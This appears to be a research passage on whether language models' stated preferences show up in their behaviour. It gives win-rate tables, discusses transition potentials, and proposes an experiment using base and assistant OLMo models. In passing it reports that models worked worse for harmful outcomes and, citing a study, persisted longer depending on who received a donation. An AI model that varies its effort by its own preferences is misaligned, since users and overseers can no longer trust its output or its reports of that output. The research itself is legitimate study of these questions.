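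| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they ranked high, even though the other rows show that their work could get better or worse. They may not have believed that the sponsor would pay, but they did not simply ignore the sponsor, because harmful outcomes made their work worse.

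*Value Leakage* (2026) found that when models worked on an agent task that led to a donation, how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. Preferences may therefore affect how long a model keeps working more than how well it writes. If consistent answers to direct questions about preference only sometimes predict behaviour, transition ratios are even weaker evidence, because they don't involve such a question.

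### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate the rival causes by using the same states with three requests: "give another", "give a better one" and "which do you prefer?" The 60 tasks in *Social Priors* (2026) would make good states because half are creative and half are tedious, so the experiment would include a strong preference it should detect. In that study, models had to perform the task they picked, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

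The study also let models opt out and gave this choice a utility of zero. A potential has no such zero point, so a low V can't show that a model would rather do a task than do nothing.

The 60 tasks could form five lists of 12, each with six creative and six tedious tasks. For the first two requests, the prompt would show a list in random order, name one task from it and ask for another or a better one. Short lists make the model return to the same states often. Each list has 66 pairs of tasks and 55 independent loops. If the model's answers are fairly evenly spread, about 2,100 prompts per task would detect a loop sum of 0.5. Each request would then need about 125,000 prompts per model, or about 500,000 in total for two requests and two models. Very uneven answers would require more.

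The two models should be a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version of it trained further as an assistant. Base models often don't follow instructions, so both models should also receive the requests as a document to complete. OLMo would be a good choice because its developers publish the training text, so researchers can count how often each task appears in it. Invalid answers and repetitions should have their own columns in the table of counts so that researchers can fit V with and without them.

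Every fitted V should come with a measure of circulation, such as the share of the squared log ratios that no potential explains, compared with the share expected from noise. If circulation is large, V can't support a claim about preferences.

The main test is whether utilities from the forced choices help predict V for tasks left out of the analysis. The prediction should first account for how common each task is in the training text, how long its description is, how often attempts at it fail and how many similar tasks are on the list.

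| Result | Does V reflect a preference? |
|---|---|
| Tasks with higher utility have lower V after these controls, and "better" makes the same order steeper | Supported |
| The controls predict V, and utilities add nothing | Refuted |
| Training changes the choices but leaves V as it was in the base model | Refuted |
| Utilities match V for "better" but not for "another" | Only for "better" |

Adding near-copies of one task to the list would test for the hub effect. In the sofa-bed example, raising the number of A's neighbours from two to five increases the gap from 0.69 to 1.61 nats, while the choice between A and B stays at 50–50. If the near-copies lower a task's V without changing how often the model chooses it over other tasks, similarity explains the drop.

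Changing the preferences directly would be more conclusive. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 forced choices, which moved its answers towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Researchers could use the same method to make a model choose tedious tasks, without training it on "give another", and then measure V again. If the potentials of tedious tasks fell, the transitions and the choices would evidently share a cause. If the choices reversed but V stayed the same, V would not be measuring the preference that the choices reveal, although the model could still have that preference.
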